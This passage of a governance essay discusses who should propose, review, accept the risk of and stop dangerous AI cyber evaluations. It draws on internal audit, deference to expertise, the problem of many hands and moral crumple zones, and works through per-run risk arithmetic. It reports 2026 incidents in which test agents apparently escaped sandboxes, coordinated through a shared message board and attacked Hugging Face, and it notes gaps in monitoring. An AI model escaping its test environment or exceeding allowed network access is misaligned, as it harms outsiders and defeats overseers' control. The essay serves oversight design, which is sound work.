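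Jonas Schuett (2023) defends a similar delay in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. He argues that this would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI. But staff can still use a model while its test is delayed, even though delaying a release keeps it from the public. A company could restrict internal use until the test has run. It could also approve a class of tests within fixed limits, so that only the exceptions have to wait.

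Signatures may also become routine. An executive who approves ten tests a week will soon stop reading the proposals. Schuett describes a related danger in safety frameworks, where people may adopt a "box-ticking mindset" because an honest finding could force an expensive pause. To keep signatures rare, a company can require them only for tests that combine disabled safeguards with some route to the outside world. Its board could also check how often the executive refuses or changes a proposal. An executive who approves every proposal might simply be receiving sound ones, so directors would have to read a few themselves.

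Signing a limit doesn't restrain an agent, so engineers still have to build the limit into the agent's networks, credentials and tools. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *When an AI Agent Broke Out of Its Test* (2026), wants someone assigned before the agent starts work to own those boundaries, the monitoring, the response to warnings and the decision to pause, because a sandbox "cannot own the risk".

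### Decisions by people with technical knowledge

The case for leaving more decisions to engineers draws on research into organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call one habit of these organisations "deference to expertise". According to a summary from Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, reliable organisations let decisions "migrate" to the people with the relevant expertise, and loosen their hierarchies when events move fast. Psych Safety, a guide to research on workplace safety, explains that an earlier version of the idea deliberately placed expertise above rank.

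Hospitals have also adopted the principle of deferring to expertise. Astion's *Deferring to Expertise in a High-Reliability Laboratory* cites a US health agency's view that the people closest to the work know most about it. In an emergency, the most senior person present may not be the best informed.

This fits AI evaluations in some respects. An engineer may know that a package server has its own internet connection, while an executive reads "no internet access" on a form and believes it. Each summary passed up to leadership can omit a detail like that. In early July, OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board that on-call staff had already found, so they could not use their authority to respond to it.

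However, on 27 June the on-call staff who had found the message board advised that the evaluation could continue. They knew how to investigate a network alert, but they also needed expertise in model behaviour to judge why hundreds of agents were exchanging messages. A company that defers to experts therefore still has to decide which experts a problem needs.

Weick and Sutcliffe were not writing about AI evaluations, and their principle mainly concerns work already under way, when a surprise leaves little time to consult anyone. The lack of time is a good reason to let an on-call engineer stop a test, but the principle gives much weaker support for letting the same engineer accept a risk to strangers beforehand, when there is time to ask. An engineer may be the best judge of how likely an agent is to escape, but this doesn't settle whether another company should have to bear the risk.

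Engineers also have conflicts of interest. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too. They want to finish and release it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to.

### Why a small risk per run can be a large risk overall

Suppose a developer plans to give an unreleased model 900 hacking tasks, ten times each, with its classifiers off. An engineer estimates that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider. This is a realistic order of magnitude, since Irregular reported breaches in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. An engineer who watched a few hundred runs would probably see no harm.

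Each run then has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 9,000 are harmless is 0.9999^9000, or about 41%, so the chance of at least one harmful run is about 59%.

If the team adds a control that makes harm 100 times rarer, the chance of harm per run falls to one in a million, and the chance of at least one harmful run falls to about 0.9%. OpenAI reported a roughly 100-fold reduction from its production software and instructions.

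| Number of independent runs | Chance of at least one harmful run, at 1 in 10,000 per run | The same, with the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 90,000 | 99.99% | 8.6% |

If nine teams shared the work equally, each could accurately report a risk below 10%, and no team would see that the company was more likely than not to harm someone. A company therefore has to set its tolerance for the whole programme of tests. Leaders might accept, for example, at most a 1% chance of harming an outsider over these 9,000 runs. Each run could then carry a risk of about 1.1 in a million, a limit that engineers can design for. If the company ran ten times as many tests under the same overall limit, it would have to cut the risk of each run to a tenth.

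This arrangement needs both leaders, who can see the whole programme and decide how much risk is tolerable, and engineers, who estimate the risk of a run and find ways to reduce it. But neither group should put much faith in the estimate. Even after 9,000 harmless runs, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about 1 in 3,000. They would need about three million harmless runs to confirm a rate of one in a million, so the approver is relying on an analysis of the controls instead.

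#### When the runs are not independent

The multiplication works only if the runs don't affect each other. At OpenAI in July, agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service, so an agent that found a way out could help others follow.

Shared infrastructure also allows a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an example from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where every safety system had at least one duplicate. But two days before the accident of March 1979, workers had left valves closed after a routine test, so backup cooling water couldn't get through. No indicator in the control room showed the mistake.

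Suppose the control in the hypothetical evaluation runs on one shared server, and there is a 5% chance that a misconfiguration leaves every run unprotected. The chance of at least one harmful run is then 0.95 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 59%, or about 3.8%. That is about four times the earlier figure, and the possible server fault accounts for more than three-quarters of it. The company would learn more by having someone attack the server than by refining its estimate of the agents' behaviour.

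A shared fault also affects how severe the harm is likely to be. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a harmful outcome would usually involve one or two agents, but about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. When runs share a weakness, the chance that anything goes wrong can be lower than the simple formula gives, but the worst case is far more serious. An approver therefore needs estimates of both the probability of harm and the worst plausible outcome.

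### An independent check inside the company

Someone other than the engineers and their executives could check these estimates. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies banks' three-line model to AI companies. Research and product managers are the first line, the risk and legal departments are the second, and internal audit is the third, checking the other two for the board.

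For a dangerous test, responsibility would run from the research lead up to an executive such as the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between two executives because this can dilute it.

In his later paper, Schuett explains why directors need auditors as well as a chief risk officer. The risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. At OpenAI, an auditor could have told the board that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover a major cyber evaluation. As far as Schuett could tell from public information in 2024, none of the leading AI developers had an internal audit function.

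*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what an internal audit team might examine. An audit of governance covers who can make each decision, how problems are escalated and who can override controls. It is relatively cheap because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but it can miss what is happening in the company's systems. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known flaws unpatched before a major data breach in 2017. An auditor of AI evaluations would therefore need to compare the approved network limits with the traffic logs.

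Internal audit is too slow to approve individual tests. Gomez and colleagues report that companies typically audit even high-risk areas about once a year, and that a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Auditors who approved a test would also later be auditing their own decision. Any challenge before the test has to come from the risk department or another independent reviewer.

Evidence that this arrangement reduces risk is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed the three-line model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, that survey measured only perceived risk, and none of this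 research concerned AI developers.

Schuett also reports several criticisms. The risk department may become too close to the managers it is supposed to challenge, or may see only what they choose to show it. Senior executives can find informal ways to influence the auditors. The extra layers may also create a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

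### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

That last criticism describes what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) introduced it in an article on government officials, so many of whom contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejected the ideas that the person at the top should answer for everything and that everyone should share responsibility, because he argued that both distort what responsibility means.

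Requiring leaders to sign every approval may not make anyone accountable. A chief executive can "take full responsibility" for a test and suffer no consequences, while nobody asks what the head of research knew. Reviewers can also avoid responsibility by pointing to one another, with the excuse Thompson discusses, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuses one reviewer, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible.

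Thompson admits that his remedy is ironic, because he wants more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". Investigators of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion found that workers had not known who was in charge at the time. The agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it, and the US government later split the agency into three. An extra reviewer on an AI evaluation helps if they must answer a particular question, such as whether the agents can reach the internet, but five people who each sign a general statement that the test is acceptable may be worse than one.

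Precise roles also help after an accident. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for sentences such as "Information was not shared", which don't identify the office that needs to change. He doesn't think investigators always have to publish names, but they need to know who made each decision. Otherwise, they can't tell whether someone performed a sensible role badly or the role itself was flawed.

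When responsibility is unclear, blame may also fall on the nearest operator, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

At Three Mile Island, operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a key tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, a fault Airbus already knew about and had begun to correct.

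In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Media coverage soon focused on the driver, who had been looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and it disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever it was in control.

The equivalent person in an AI evaluation is the on-call responder. Giving responders the authority to stop runs could make their position worse, because after an accident everyone can ask why they didn't use it. Elish cites research showing that people are bad at taking over from an automated system at the last moment. Blaming a responder would be fair only if they had a clear alert, a working way to stop the runs, and enough time to act.

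Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent, and OpenAI's on-call staff did give bad advice on 27 June. The public reaction to the 2026 incidents has not followed her pattern very closely either. Corsaro complained in HSToday that coverage blamed a "rogue AI", which puts the blame on the machine instead of its operator. Meta blamed its contractor. Both explanations still draw attention away from whoever approved the test.

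Elish also gives an example where the operator was not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. People may be less likely to blame an operator when an accident is investigated before it becomes public.

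### A say for outsiders

Under the arrangements described so far, only people who work for the developer or sit on its board could decide, which excludes the outsiders a test might harm. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI policy has concentrated on product releases and neglected what companies do with their strongest models internally. She compares AI developers to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. Governments oversee how such laboratories work as well as what they produce.

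Competition strengthens her argument. A leader who delays a test may fall behind a rival, while most of the possible harm falls on other people. An internal reviewer works for the same company and probably owns shares in it. Schuett, who argues for internal audit, also wants regulation because developers should not "grade their own homework".

Toner suggests that companies run the usual pre-release safety tests on their best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. In the longer term, she would consider compulsory incident reports and "resident examiners", government supervisors who work inside a company as they do at major banks. But if the quarterly tests included hacking with safeguards off, they would add thousands of dangerous runs a year. An examiner would need to check the conditions of each test as well as the scores.

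Outsiders also struggle to be both independent and well informed. Thompson notes that the experts who know an industry best often share its outlook. For offshore drilling, he supports adding a council of citizens who would give more weight to the public and challenge the experts. A similar council for AI could help set a developer's tolerance for harm to people outside the company, which is largely a question of values, but it would be much less useful for judging whether a network rule works.

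An evaluator from outside the company isn't necessarily a good check. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues listed Irregular's cyber assessments among the external evaluations that developers already used. Some of Irregular's test environments later gave models access to the internet. Outside reviewers also need sensitive information about unreleased models, which increases the risk of a leak.

Another objection is that companies will hide failures if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school raises this fear in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. His colleague Chris Parker points to product recalls, where companies have reasons to report a defect and face penalties if they fail to act. A regulator could likewise treat prompt reports leniently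 and concealed failures harshly. Relying on goodwill alone seems unwise, since Google confirmed its own case only after a newspaper asked about it.

Congress has considered giving outsiders some power. According to Buie-Moltz, two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to remain able to shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, includes independent audits and incident reports. As Buie-Moltz describes them, neither bill would require a developer to get outside approval before running a dangerous test. OpenAI's embedded assessors can examine some of its work but cannot veto it.

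### Dividing the decisions for one cyber evaluation

The four positions conflict over parts of the hypothetical evaluation of 9,000 runs. In this version, the team turns off the classifiers but keeps the instruction to leave other people's systems alone. The agents can download software from an internal server, and each has two hours per task. The table shows one possible allocation of the decisions, and "disputed" marks the cells on which supporters of the positions would disagree.

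| Decision | Who proposes | Who reviews | Who accepts the risk | Who may stop the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: 900 tasks, ten runs each | Evaluation engineer | A researcher from another team, who checks that the tasks are solvable and the repeats necessary | Head of evaluations, within the limit that leaders set for the whole programme | Evaluation engineer or head of evaluations |
| Safeguards: classifiers off, instructions on | Evaluation engineer | Safety specialists outside the team | A named executive (disputed) | On-call responder or any reviewer |
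| Environment: internal download server, no other connection | Infrastructure engineer | Security staff who try to break out of the sandbox, plus an outside assessor (disputed) | The same executive (disputed) | Infrastructure or security staff |
| Objective: find a secret string by using the intended flaw | Evaluation engineer | A specialist in model behaviour | Head of evaluations | On-call responder or any reviewer |
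| Autonomy: two hours per task, no approval of individual steps | Evaluation engineer | Security and model-behaviour specialists together | The same executive (disputed) | On-call responder, an automatic cut-off, or a federal official in an emergency (disputed) |

One executive makes the three disputed decisions on accepting risk, so that the same person considers the classifiers and the network together. Someone who favours deference to expertise would give these decisions to the head of evaluations, who better understands what each setting does. That seems reasonable if security staff have confirmed that the network is sealed. Here the download server might provide a way out of the network, so risk to outsiders is hard to rule out. The military practice of having more senior people decide on greater risks is therefore a better guide.

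Supporters of outside oversight would object that the executive still benefits from the test. They could ask for an assessor with the power to refuse an internet connection, or at least to publish a disagreement. A developer might accept the power to publish more readily because it wouldn't delay an urgent test. An internal risk department could do much of the same checking with less risk of a leak, but it couldn't offer the public the same assurance.

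Internal audit is not in the table because auditors should not approve work they will later examine. They would check afterwards that the executive had signed before the first run and that the server was configured as the form described.

The four positions agree most about stopping. It makes sense to let many people stop a run, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some time and computing, while a mistaken decision to continue can harm someone who never agreed to the test. The positions disagree about whether federal officials should have this power. Officials could act if a company refused to, but they would probably learn of a problem later than the company's own staff, and a company that feared a shutdown might be slower to tell them. Before a run could restart, whatever went wrong would have to be reviewed and the executive would have to accept the risk again.
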